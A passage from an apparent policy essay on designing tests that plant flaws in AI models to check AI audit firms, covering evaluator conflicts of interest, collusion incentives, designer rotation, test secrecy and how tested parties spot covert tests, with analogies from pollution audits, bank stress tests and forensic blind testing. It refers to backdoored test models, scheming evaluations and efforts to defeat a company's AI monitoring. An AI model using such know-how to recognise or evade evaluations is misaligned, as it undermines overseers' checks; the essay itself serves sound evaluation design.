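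The same organisations also work together repeatedly. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, tested one of the company's models before release, and spent three weeks trying to defeat part of its internal monitoring. Repeated work helps a reviewer understand the company better, but it also creates friendships like Holder's with Wada.

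Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argued in September 2026 that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with "employee-equivalent access". It reasoned that tests of a finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier in development. This is a good argument about real flaws. But if an AI company also designed planted flaws to test such an evaluator, the designers might work alongside the people they were testing.

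Published planted-flaw research already depends on close ties between the people who plant flaws and the people who look for them. Only one of the four teams in Anthropic's auditing game consisted of outsiders. In the work on *AuditBench* and the introspection adapters, the same researchers built both the flawed models and the tools for examining them.

There is nothing improper about these research designs. The researchers wanted to learn which methods work, and somebody had to build the first targets. They also published enough detail for others to build on their work. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, recreated the model from Anthropic's game. Publication reduces the advantage of insider knowledge because every validator can read the same papers.

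The same arrangement becomes a problem if a commissioner uses it to decide which firm gets a contract. A researcher might help build a set of flawed models in 2026 and join an audit firm in 2027. If a regulator then adopts those models as its test, the firm has an unfair advantage, even though the researcher has done nothing wrong and may not have known that the models would become a test.

### Current rules on independence

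The usual minimum is to disclose conflicts of interest. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators report any potential conflict. So does AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include several evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) writes that third-party evaluations often get their legitimacy from independence and a lack of conflicts, though it considers the science too young for them to certify a model as safe.

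Individual evaluators go further, but in different ways. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) and a similar statement from SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people cause biological harm, can be compared with METR's rules and AVERI's proposals:

| Organisation | Money | People with a conflict | Sensitive material |
|---|---|---|---|
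| METR | No funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but free use of their models | Tries to reduce conflicts, and discloses any that remain | Six levels of confidentiality and separate access for sensitive projects |
| Apollo Research | Generally charges a market rate that can't depend on results; no other grants or investments from clients | Anyone with a financial interest in the client stays out of the evaluation | As few people as practical have access |
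| SecureBio | Charges for some assessments and discloses it; payment can't depend on results | Discloses other potential conflicts | Keeps some test tasks entirely private |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* (proposals) | No heavy dependence on one client; a move away from direct payment by the audited company | No direct shareholding for lead auditors; cooling-off periods when staff change sides | Secure environments in which the company can't watch the tests |

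Most of these rules are about money. Apollo Research defends charging on the grounds that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger and older industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that a fee independent of the result isn't enough, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access after an unfavourable report. METR doesn't charge a fee, but it still needs companies to let it use their unreleased models. Nobody has found an arrangement that completely removes evaluators' dependence on the companies they test.

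Controls on information do more to stop leavers taking documents. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename and making a separate copy of METR's code for each evaluation, which only the people involved can open. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions and learn that even confirming they don't have access to a model can reveal something, by ruling that model out. Similarly, a designer who tells a friend that this year's test contains no backdoors has ruled out one kind of flaw.

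METR's strictest controls protect the companies' secrets. It shares its own tasks and methods more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work. That suits an organisation that tests AI models, but one that tested validators with planted flaws would need to guard its tests most closely.

SecureBio's rules are closer to what such a designer would need. SecureBio keeps one set of tasks secret from everyone outside the organisation and regularly compares models' results on those tasks with their results on the rest. It doesn't give AI companies the solutions to its other private tasks, and it reports only summary results so that the companies can't work out which tasks to practise. These rules protect the tests from the companies, but an employee who left SecureBio would still remember the tasks.

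Cooling-off periods are the only item in the table aimed directly at people who change jobs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, they apply to staff who move between an auditing organisation and a company it audits. A rule worded that way wouldn't cover someone who designs tests for a regulator and then joins an audit firm.

Because the pool of experts is small, the report also suggests an alternative to long cooling-off periods. Someone who has recently left an AI company could work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, rather than lead it. This is sensible for an ordinary conflict of interest, since a subcontractor has less influence over the conclusion. But it could be the worst possible role in a planted-flaw test, because a former designer wouldn't need any authority over the audit to suggest that a colleague search the training data for a certain phrase.

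Law and policy have so far concentrated on the relationship between developer and auditor, as the Illinois rules on financial interests do. The White House accord of September 2026 deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). People in the assessment business have asked for more. Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI assessments, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO* (2026). A working auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The problem they describe is real, though both have a commercial interest in the rules, since strict requirements tend to favour established firms.

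A waiting-period rule for planted-flaw tests would have to cover test designers explicitly, and the length of the wait should depend on how long the tests stay in use. If a regulator reuses the same flawed models for three years, a designer who leaves soon after they are finished and waits one year can still bring a validator answers that will stay current for two more years. The regulator could lengthen the wait, which would make the design job less attractive to people with other offers. Or it could retire the flaws whenever a designer leaves, which costs more but lets people change jobs freely.

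The rule should also apply before anyone resigns. Holder was inspecting KPMG while she hoped to work there, and Wada sent her his résumé for a job at KPMG weeks before he read out the 2017 list. The rule could require a designer who is talking to a validator about a job to report it and to stop working on any test that the validator will take.

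## Rotating designers and separating them from validators

A validator and a designer who make a secret deal both take a risk, so the deal must be worth more than the risk costs them. It pays when

G > p × F + c

G is what the validator gains from a better score, p is the chance that someone exposes the deal, F is the sum of both sides' penalties, and c is the burden of helping on the designer, in effort or guilt.

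Suppose, using invented figures, that the gain is $200,000, the penalties total $500,000, the designer's cost is $20,000 and the chance of exposure is 10%. The deal then has an expected cost of 10% × $500,000 + $20,000 = $70,000, which leaves the two sides $130,000 to share. To stop it, the commissioner would have to raise the chance of exposure above ($200,000 − $20,000) / $500,000, or 36%. If the chance of exposure stayed at 10%, the penalties would have to exceed $1.8 million.

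The condition adds the two sides' penalties together because the validator can compensate the designer for the risk. A heavy fine on designers alone just makes their help more expensive. Penalties are also limited, because few designers could pay a fine of over a million dollars, and the KPMG convictions show that criminal penalties may not last. Commissioners therefore have good reason to reduce the gain as well, by making any one designer's help worth less.

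### Why collusion is a contract problem

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that became an influential 1986 article, attributes collusion to how an organisation pays people rather than to how honest they are. An owner can't tell whether a worker's poor results come from bad conditions or from lack of effort. The owner therefore hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds evidence. If the evidence would cost the worker money, the worker will pay the supervisor to hide it. The more the worker's pay depends on the supervisor's report, the larger the bribe the worker can afford.

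The owner can respond by paying the supervisor at least as much to report the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it. If that is too expensive, the owner can let less depend on the report. Tirole argues that such coalitions can considerably reduce supervision and communication within an organisation.

In a planted-flaw test, the commissioner is the owner, the validator is the worker, and the designer and referee share the supervisor's job. Awarding a large contract to the top scorer makes G large, which provides the money for a side deal. Awarding smaller contracts to several good scorers would reduce the temptation to collude, even if no one became more honest.

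Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to cover supervisors who take money to stop looking, as well as those who misreport what they found. A referee who marks a vague answer as correct is misreporting. A designer who agrees to plant only easy flaws is closer to a supervisor who has stopped looking. That is harder to catch, and checking the marking more carefully wouldn't help, because every document in the test is accurate. The flaw was there, the validator found it, and the referee marked it correctly.

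### Keeping designers' pay secret

A designer with a well-paid job has more to lose from a side deal. In the example, a deal has a 10% chance of being exposed, so a designer who would then lose a pay premium of 13 loses 1.3 on average by taking part. That loss equals the entire gain the two sides had to share. But a premium of 13 would mean paying each designer $1.3 million above the going rate.

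Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, show that an organisation can sometimes do better by varying its monitors' incentives at random and letting only the monitor know the result. Suppose the commissioner gives the premium to half of its designers and keeps secret which half. An audit firm that wants a deal now has to guess what to offer:

- A low offer tempts only the designers without the premium. Half the time the firm keeps nearly all of the 1.3. The other half, the designer refuses and reports the approach. If being reported costs the firm 2, it loses 0.35 on average.
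- A high offer tempts everyone, but it leaves the firm with nothing.

Neither offer is worth making, and the commissioner has spent half as much on premiums. This works only if the firm loses enough when an offer is refused. If it lost less than 1.3 from a reported approach, a low offer would be worth the risk.

Ortner and Chassang find that random pay is the best policy only for some patterns of private information that people already have. Designers differ in how much risk they would take, and the audit firm already has to guess at that. If this uncertainty is enough to discourage offers, removing the premium from half the designers could make a low offer attractive again. Ortner and Chassang also propose using unverified reports of wrongdoing to evaluate a policy change. Under the conditions in the published version of *Making corruption harder*, a change is an improvement if reports increase.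 So if a commissioner introduces secret premiums and more designers then report suspicious offers, that is an encouraging sign, other things being equal.

Secret pay is also hard to keep secret. Colleagues compare salaries, and a designer who wants a deal can show the firm a payslip.

### What rotation does

No court will enforce a bribe, so one side has to trust the other. Suppose the designer helps first, and the firm promises to pay 0.85 afterwards to cover the designer's cost and half of the 1.3. Once the firm has its score, it has a reason to pay only if it expects enough future help from the same designer. Each further deal is worth 0.65 to the firm, so it would need to expect at least 1.3 more deals. The firm will probably pay if it faces the same designer every year, but probably not if it will never see the designer again. A designer who expects not to be paid has no reason to help.

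The same reasoning applies to tacit favours, since a designer who can't be appointed twice gains nothing by going easy on a firm. It is weaker if designers know each other, because a firm that cheats one may lose the trust of the others. It doesn't apply to job offers, which a firm can honour long after the designer has stopped setting tests. Rotation could even make such offers more tempting, since it regularly leaves designers looking for new work.

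Rotation also changes which flaws the tests contain, which helps even when everyone is honest. In the earlier example with two flaw families, a designer planted 90% of flaws from family A, and a score-maximising firm found only 70.2% of real flaws as a result. Suppose the commissioner adds a designer who plants 90% from family B and picks one of the two by coin toss. A firm that doesn't know which designer was picked scores best by dividing its effort equally between the families, and it then finds 86.5% of real flaws. If the firm finds out, it can specialise for each test and its average falls to 77.4%, so the designer's name is worth keeping secret even if nobody leaks the flaws.

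These benefits depend on the designers differing from each other. If the new designer planted 80% of the flaws from family A instead, the firm would still put most of its effort there and find 75.7% of real flaws. Two designers who learned from the same papers and use the same training code may be about that similar, even if they have never met.

Rotation has other drawbacks. Designers need practice to plant flaws that are real and that a good validator could find, and each new designer starts without it. Rotation also raises the risk of leaks, because more people learn how the test works. If each former designer independently had a 5% chance of leaking something important, the chance that at least one of ten would do so is about 40%. Scores also become harder to compare from year to year, since a firm's score may rise only because the new designer's flaws are easier to find.

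### Evidence from Gujarat, the laboratory and factory audits

The best field evidence on assignment and payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire a private auditor every year, and they chose and paid the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things:

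| | Ordinary plants | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Unannounced repeat measurements of 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

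Under the old system, many auditors seem to have made up their numbers. The average price of an audit was too low to cover the required measurements. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of ordinary plants met the legal limit, while repeat measurements found 59% of them above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest auditors. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop coming from the dirtiest plants.

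Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved on its own. They argue that each part needs the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor caught being lenient would attract plants that wanted leniency. Without repeat measurements, a plant could secretly top up the auditor's fee. And random assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover the work. The accuracy bonus has some separate evidence, since reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

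The study also suggests that rotation alone is not enough. Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing a plant more than three years in a row and could withdraw the licence of any firm that filed a false report, but neither rule prevented the false readings. A plant that had to change auditors could choose the next one, so lenient firms had plenty of work.

In a planted-flaw test, the validator is in the audited plant's position and the designer is in the auditor's. If audit firms chose and paid the people who tested them, designers would have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. Duflo and colleagues also mention the economist Rahman's theoretical proposal that an employer change something at random and check whether the monitor reports it, which resembles a planted-flaw test. They consider repeat measurements a good substitute because pollution varies anyway.

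Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of rotation better than studies of real reforms, which governments often introduce after a scandal, when officials are being more careful anyway. In *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), Abbink had participants play potential bribers and public officials. Some pairs stayed together, while others changed at random every round. Changing partners significantly reduced both the size of bribes and the number of bad decisions that resulted from them.

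Later experiments suggest that rotation works mainly by weakening trust. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, participants playing officials were more likely to take a stranger's bribe and give nothing in return. The Germans who played firms anticipated this and offered bribes less often. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning the favour. In that case, rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but it reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted and the number of bad decisions.

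These games differ greatly from AI auditing. A new partner in the laboratory is a stranger, but a new test designer may have already worked with many of the people at the audit firm.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. According to a later summary by the same researchers, audit teams reported fewer violations when they had been to the supplier before, or when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. Both results support the case for rotating auditors and paying them centrally, although nobody assigned the teams at random.

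However, less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations, so a buyer that replaced a familiar expert with an unfamiliar beginner could lose as much as it gained. The same could happen with designers, since a beginner might accidentally set an easy test.

### How the EU separates testers from defenders

European banks already work under detailed rules of this kind. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires important financial firms to let skilled hackers attack their live systems, usually every three years. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the staff who defend the systems don't know it is a test. The organisers have to keep two groups of specialists apart, as they would in a planted-flaw test, although here the hackers look for weaknesses that already exist.

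The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). They follow an older scheme called TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank (ECB) describes in the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). Five groups take part:

| Group | Job | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | Runs the test from inside the bank | As small as possible, and needs to consult the authority before telling any defender |
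| Threat intelligence provider | Works out who might attack the bank and how | Always an outside company |
| Testers | Carry out the attack | Can't work for a company that is defending the bank at the same time |
| Defenders | Protect the bank as usual | Learn about the test only after the attack, unless there is a strong reason to tell them sooner |
| Test managers | Oversee the test for the authority | Can refuse to recognise a test if they suspect foul play |

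Under the rules, the intelligence provider proposes the scenarios and the testers turn them into an attack. One company may do both jobs, but only with separate teams, and the intelligence staff may not report to the testers. This makes it harder for testers to steer the scenarios towards attacks they already know how to carry out.

A bank can sometimes use its own staff as testers, but the ECB is concerned that they know which attacks the bank can detect and could avoid or choose those attacks without meaning to. Under DORA, the largest banks must always use outside testers, and a firm that uses its own must bring in outside ones for every third test, as the FMA, Austria's financial regulator, explains in *DORA*. A team that mixes internal and outside testers counts as internal, so a bank can't satisfy the rule by adding one consultant.

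The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) goes further and strongly recommends using new outside companies for every test, on the grounds that a new company brings different methods and a fresh view. This variety matters especially here because testers and defenders go through the attack together afterwards, so the defenders learn how those testers work. The guidance also warns that frequent staff changes during a test can harm it.

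In its guidance, the ECB also notes that the field is small and that a tester may know someone on the bank's defending team. It recommends that companies use a code name for the bank even while preparing a quote. Otherwise, a salesperson who mentions the client's name could give away the test months before it starts.

TIBER-EU also makes cheating less worthwhile, because its tests have no pass or fail mark and are meant to show the bank its strengths and weaknesses. In the side-deal condition, this means G is small. A commissioner that uses planted flaws to choose between audit firms can't copy this feature, because its choice depends on the scores.

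The main weakness of the European system is that the bank still selects and pays its testers, although the authority can reject a company that doesn't meet the requirements. This looks risky given what happened in Gujarat. A testing company that wants more work has some reason to avoid embarrassing a bank, because even a bank that has to use someone else next time can recommend the company to other banks. The problem is probably less serious than it was in Gujarat, where a bad reading could get a plant closed, because the European test has no pass mark.

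The ban on working for both sides also has a gap. The Commission's regulation covers testers whose company does defensive work at the same time, but it sets no waiting period for someone who left the defending team last month. The ECB's guidance covers a company's earlier services to the bank if they create a conflict of interest, but this rule doesn't extend to individual testers.

### A scheme for AI validators

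A regulator that wanted to test a group of AI audit firms every year could combine the random assignment and central payment from Gujarat with the European separation of planning from testing. It might start with a pool of fifteen designers from at least six organisations, none of which sells audits. Each round would then go as follows:

1. Every audit firm pays the same fee into a central fund. The fund pays designers a flat rate that covers careful work and doesn't depend on anyone's score.
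2. A separate team of analysts decides which flaw families matter. The designers decide how to build the flaws.
3. The audit firms hand in the tools they will use. Only then does the regulator draw three designers by lot, each from a different organisation, leaving out the three who served in the last round.
4. Each designer builds a third of the flaws alone, without seeing the others' work. All the firms face the same flaws, so no firm gets an easier test by luck.
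5. An independent team rechecks a random fifth of the flaws to confirm that they are present and as difficult as the designer reported. Designers whose reports were accurate earn more in the next round they serve.
6. A referee who doesn't know which firm wrote which report does the scoring.

The draw can make a side deal worth less than it costs. Suppose a firm faces the gain and cost from the side-deal example and has one friend among the twelve eligible designers. The friend has a one in four chance of being drawn and would then build a third of the test. If the firm's gain is proportional to the share of the flaws it learns about, a deal made before the draw is worth 2 × 1/4 × 1/3, or 0.17 on average. A deal made after the friend is drawn is worth 0.67, still slightly less than the 0.7 it costs.

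That margin is small, and the gain may not be proportional to the share of answers a firm knows. If buyers hire only the top scorer and the leading firms are nearly equal, knowing a third of the answers could be enough to win. The regulator would then need a larger pool, smaller contracts or a better chance of catching a deal. It would also need a waiting period for designers who leave to join audit firms.

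The weakest point is the pool of designers, because the field is so small. Excluding the audit firms removes some of the best candidates. Developers' staff could fill some of the places, but their employers might prefer auditors who miss things. The remaining candidates would probably have learned from the same published work, and many would know each other. A draw from this pool could select three designers from three organisations who all use the same training method to plant the same kinds of flaw.

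The regulator could check for this before the first round by asking each of the fifteen candidates to build a sample flaw, then running several standard auditing tools on the samples. If a single tool found twelve of them, the pool would have little variety, and the regulator should look for designers with different training before planning how to rotate them.

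## Unannounced tests and secrecy about what is tested

Rotating designers makes the next test harder to predict, but the commissioner still has to decide how much to reveal to validators. The commissioner can hide the test's content, meaning which flaw families it covers and how designers plant them. Schools do this when they announce an exam's date but keep the questions secret. The commissioner can also hide the test's timing by not revealing which of a validator's jobs is the test. Police do this when they check drivers' speed at unannounced times, even though every driver knows the limit.

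### When to announce the content

Keeping test content secret can discourage people from preparing at all. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares examiners with police who can't patrol every road. If the police hide their locations, drivers face the same small risk of a fine everywhere. Secrecy works if that risk is enough to deter speeding, because drivers then slow down on every road. If the risk is too small, they speed everywhere, and the police would do better to announce their locations so that drivers at least slow down there.

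Exams work the same way. Pupils who learn easily will study the whole subject if they don't know the questions, but those who find learning hard may give up, and would learn more if the teacher told them exactly what to study.

Suppose there are ten flaw families, and a test covers three of them. For each family that comes up, an audit firm that has prepared for it gains $100,000 in new business. If the firm doesn't know which three will come up, preparing for any one family is worth $30,000 on average. A firm that can prepare for $20,000 per family will prepare for all ten, and a firm that needs $50,000 will prepare for none. If the commissioner names the three, both firms prepare for those three. It could also name five families and draw three of them by lot, which makes preparing for each named family worth $60,000:

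| What the commissioner announces | Families prepared at $20,000 each | Families prepared at $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Five families, of which it will test three | 5 | 5 |
| The three families it will test | 3 | 3 |

No single choice about what to announce suits both firms. To keep everything secret and still get the second firm to prepare for all ten families, the commissioner would have to raise the reward above $167,000 per family or test more than five.

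Some families of flaws also take longer to learn to detect than others. A firm might need a few weeks to learn to search training data for suspicious documents, but a year to learn to find faults that appear only after long use. Lazear's reasoning would then favour announcing that the test will include the family that takes longer to learn, and not disclosing whether it will include the others.

### Rewards that a firm can't predict

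Even a firm that is certain to prepare may put most of its effort into whatever it finds easiest. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this argument holds.

Ederer and colleagues extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks. In their version, the worker has two tasks and finds one easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The employer wants some effort on both. If it publishes a fixed rate of pay for each task, workers put too much effort into the one they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of published rates can get both types of worker to do some of each task, even if workers may choose between several sets.

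Their remedy is to write two pay schedules, one favouring each task, and choose between them at random after the worker finishes. Suppose an audit firm has 4 units of effort. One schedule pays 3 per unit for flaw family A and 1 for family B, and the other does the reverse. A firm that puts all its effort into A earns either 12 or 4, an average of 8. A firm that divides its effort equally earns 8 for certain. A cautious firm will therefore divide its effort, even if it finds A slightly easier.

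A firm that doesn't mind risk will still spend everything on A. This is the method's main weakness, and it matters for AI auditing because attitudes to risk probably vary with firm size. A small firm whose survival depends on one result has good reason to hedge, but a large firm with many contracts can survive a bad result. If the commissioner hires only the top scorer, firms may prefer to gamble, since a safe middling score won't get them hired.

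Ederer and colleagues identify two other cases in which published rates are better. If the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, it can pay more for the other one without exposing the worker to risk. If the employer doesn't much need balanced effort, the extra pay that workers demand for accepting uncertainty isn't worth it. A commissioner that can hire one specialist for each flaw family is close to this second case.

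Random rewards work best when the worker only slightly prefers one task and the scores contain little measurement error. When pay depends mostly on one task, it also depends mostly on the error in measuring that task, whereas equal rates spread the risk over two measurements. Secret weights would therefore work better in a test with many planted flaws than in one with few.

The earlier example, in which a coin toss chose between two designers, didn't depend on firms being cautious, because extra effort on one family of flaws brought diminishing returns. Where returns diminish in this way, keeping the mix of flaws secret should work even on a firm that likes risk, provided the test doesn't reward gambling.

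### The argument over bank stress tests

The fullest public debate about keeping test content secret concerns bank stress tests. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and uses the result to set how much capital the bank must have to absorb losses. These tests contain no planted flaws, but a bank that knew the details could still prepare for the test instead of for a recession. Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, warned in 2016 that fully disclosing the models behind the estimates would let banks take risks in areas the test captured poorly. Banks complained that under secrecy they could prepare as well as possible and still fail unexpectedly, at high cost.

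Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, show that secrecy has both benefits and drawbacks. The paper's 2020 draft considers one bank that can buy a safe asset or a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only a rough estimate. If the regulator reveals an estimate high enough for the bank to pass, the bank buys the risky asset even when it knows the estimate is wrong. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank is more careful but may also avoid good investments for fear of failing the test.

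The regulator can often solve this second problem by making the secret test easier. When it can set the pass mark freely, secrecy always beats full disclosure. Partial disclosure, such as telling the bank whether the estimate is above or below a certain level, can be better still, especially if the bank has a strong appetite for risk. But when a regulator has to apply one pass mark to very different banks, Leitner and Williams find that full disclosure beats secrecy, because no single mark is easy enough for some banks and hard enough for others.

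The Federal Reserve has since moved a long way towards openness. In October 2025 it issued two proposals inviting public comment on the models, on material changes to them, and on each year's scenarios (summarised by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). Governor Stephen Miran supported the plan, arguing in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Miran, 2025) that disclosure would increase trust, make requirements more predictable and improve the models by exposing them to criticism. Governor Michael Barr opposed it. In a statement with the same title (Barr, 2025), he predicted gaming by banks and an "ossified exercise" that would give "illusory comfort". He had earlier compared full transparency to handing out the test in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*.

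The board approved the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr voted against them. The Federal Reserve will now seek comment on its scenarios every year and average each bank's two latest results when it sets capital requirements. The averaging starts in 2028, so that it uses only models the public has had a chance to comment on (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn). The Federal Reserve expects requirements to swing about half as much from year to year, with little change in their overall level. It is too early to know whether banks will game the published models as Barr expects.

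A commissioner of planted-flaw tests can avoid part of this dispute by publishing how it marks a test but not what the test contains. Audit firms have a fair claim to know how many points they lose for a false report, how precise an answer must be, and how to appeal, and none of these rules reveals which flaw to look for. A nervous firm that doesn't know the rules might report every trivial problem to be safe, much as a nervous bank avoids good investments.

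The commissioner could also publish the flaws after retiring them. Otherwise outsiders can't check whether a secret test was fair, and testers do make mistakes. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory that secretly tests its own analysts, once prepared what it believed was a sample of cocaine. An analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine, and was right, because the people preparing the sample had contaminated it. An AI audit firm that found an accidental second flaw in a planted model would need some way to show that its finding was correct. But firms will study the published flaws to learn the designers' habits, so publication works best when designers change often and build new flaws each time.

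### How people behave when they know it is a test

A firm can still put its best people on a job it knows to be a test, even if the test's content is secret. Researchers have measured in hospitals how much ordinary work can change under observation.

Inspectors from the organisation that accredits most American hospitals arrive without notice and stay for about a week. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared Medicare patients admitted during those weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. Across 1,984 hospitals, 7.03% of patients admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). In major teaching hospitals, the death rate was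 5.93% for patients admitted during inspections and 6.41% for the others.

The effect is small, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. But the timing of a visit has little to do with how ill that week's patients are. When the researchers reassigned the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, fewer than 1% of the reshuffled sets produced a drop as large. They couldn't show what the staff did differently. The number of admissions and the length of stays hardly changed, so perhaps the staff were more careful.

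These inspections were unannounced, but hospital staff knew about them once the inspectors arrived, and the hospitals then performed slightly better than usual. To see ordinary work, a tester has to keep the test secret until the work is finished.

Forensic laboratories have tried unannounced tests, though most test analysts openly, with samples that look nothing like real evidence. A 1977 study sent American laboratories both open tests and samples disguised as routine work. The laboratories missed more on the disguised samples and also reported more things that weren't there, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019). Analysts trying harder on open tests may not fully explain the difference, because open tests can also be too easy. *Blind testing in firearms* reports this complaint from several researchers.

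### How analysts in Houston recognised tests

Hundl and colleagues describe the Houston programme, which began in 2015. A quality team separate from the analysts invents a crime, prepares the evidence and sends it through the police property room like any other case. The team aims for these tests to make up about 5% of the laboratory's casework. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 test cases and recognised 51 of them as tests. Excluding 40 cases in which a firearms examiner knowingly gave an independent second opinion gives a fairer recognition rate of 6% (51 of 861). The recognition rate was 3% for blood and urine samples and 11% for seized drugs.

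Most of the clues had nothing to do with the science. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer. Several kits arrived together with consecutive case numbers. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody using one would put their hands. Two analysts who worked near each other received the same drug sample and noticed that their results were almost identical. One firearms examiner guessed correctly because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it.

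After each failure, the quality team changed its methods. Its members began writing with their other hand and replaced laboratory-grade drugs with street drugs that the police were about to destroy. Analysts win a Starbucks gift card for spotting a test and lose a dollar for a wrong guess. This gives them a reason to report what they notice, though Hundl and colleagues say it has also made them hyperaware of the programme. The count of 51 excludes anyone who suspected a test but did not report it.

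Analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. This is reassuring about gross errors, but some cases were easy to pass. A fingerprint case counted as satisfactory even if the analyst developed no prints, as long as they used the correct sequence of techniques. The programme was better at exposing faults in procedure. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, and the laboratory then added another check.

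### How much one clue gives away

An inconclusive clue can still be useful. Suppose 5% of an audit firm's jobs are planted tests, and that unusually tidy training records appear in 80% of the planted jobs and 5% of the genuine ones. Out of 10,000 jobs, 500 are planted, and 400 of those have tidy records. Of the 9,500 genuine jobs, 475 have them. A firm that notices tidy records can therefore raise its estimate of the probability that the job is a test from 5% to 46% (400/875).

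If the firm worked harder only on jobs with tidy records, it would be at its best for 80% of the tests while making the extra effort on fewer than 9% of its jobs. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the chance that a job is a test to 93%. When a job's records are messy, the chance that it is a test is only about 1%.

If suspicion is to stay at or below 10%, the clue can be only about twice as common in planted jobs as in genuine ones. Designers could make the planted records messier. A regulator could also make genuine records tidier by requiring every client to submit them in the same format, which would be easier than imitating a real company's particular untidiness.

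Testing more often makes concealment harder. If 20% of the jobs were planted, the same clue would raise suspicion to 80%. But very rare tests may not influence anyone. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police trying to minimise crime can do best with occasional bursts of intense surveillance. Suppose extra care on a job costs a firm $4,000 and guarantees that it finds any planted flaw, while missing one costs it $50,000. Extra care then pays when more than 8% of jobs are tests. If a regulator can afford to test only 5% of jobs, spreading the tests evenly would not give firms enough reason to take extra care. Choosing half the firms by lot each year and telling them that 10% of their jobs will be tests would give those firms enough reason. Their scores would then reflect the extra care, so a regulator that wants to measure ordinary work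 cannot warn firms in this way.

### Tip-offs at airports

Disguising a test doesn't help if someone warns the people being tested. At San Francisco airport, a private company, Covenant Aviation Security, screened passengers for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2006 that, between August 2003 and May 2004, staff of both organisations had tracked undercover testers through the terminal, on foot and by surveillance camera, and warned screeners at the checkpoints before the testers arrived.

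In April 2006, an email from TSA headquarters told security staff at airports around the country about possible undercover tests. It described one pair of testers, including a woman whose identity card showed someone who looked nothing like her. TSA's leaders told Congress in 2007 that the sender hadn't meant to tip anyone off, but a screener who had read the email would have known what to look for.

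In both cases the warnings came from people whose organisation would look better if the screeners passed. TSA employed most of the country's screeners and supervised the rest, so its staff had much the same conflict of interest as the companies that guarded nuclear sites.

### Setting up a covert test of an AI validator

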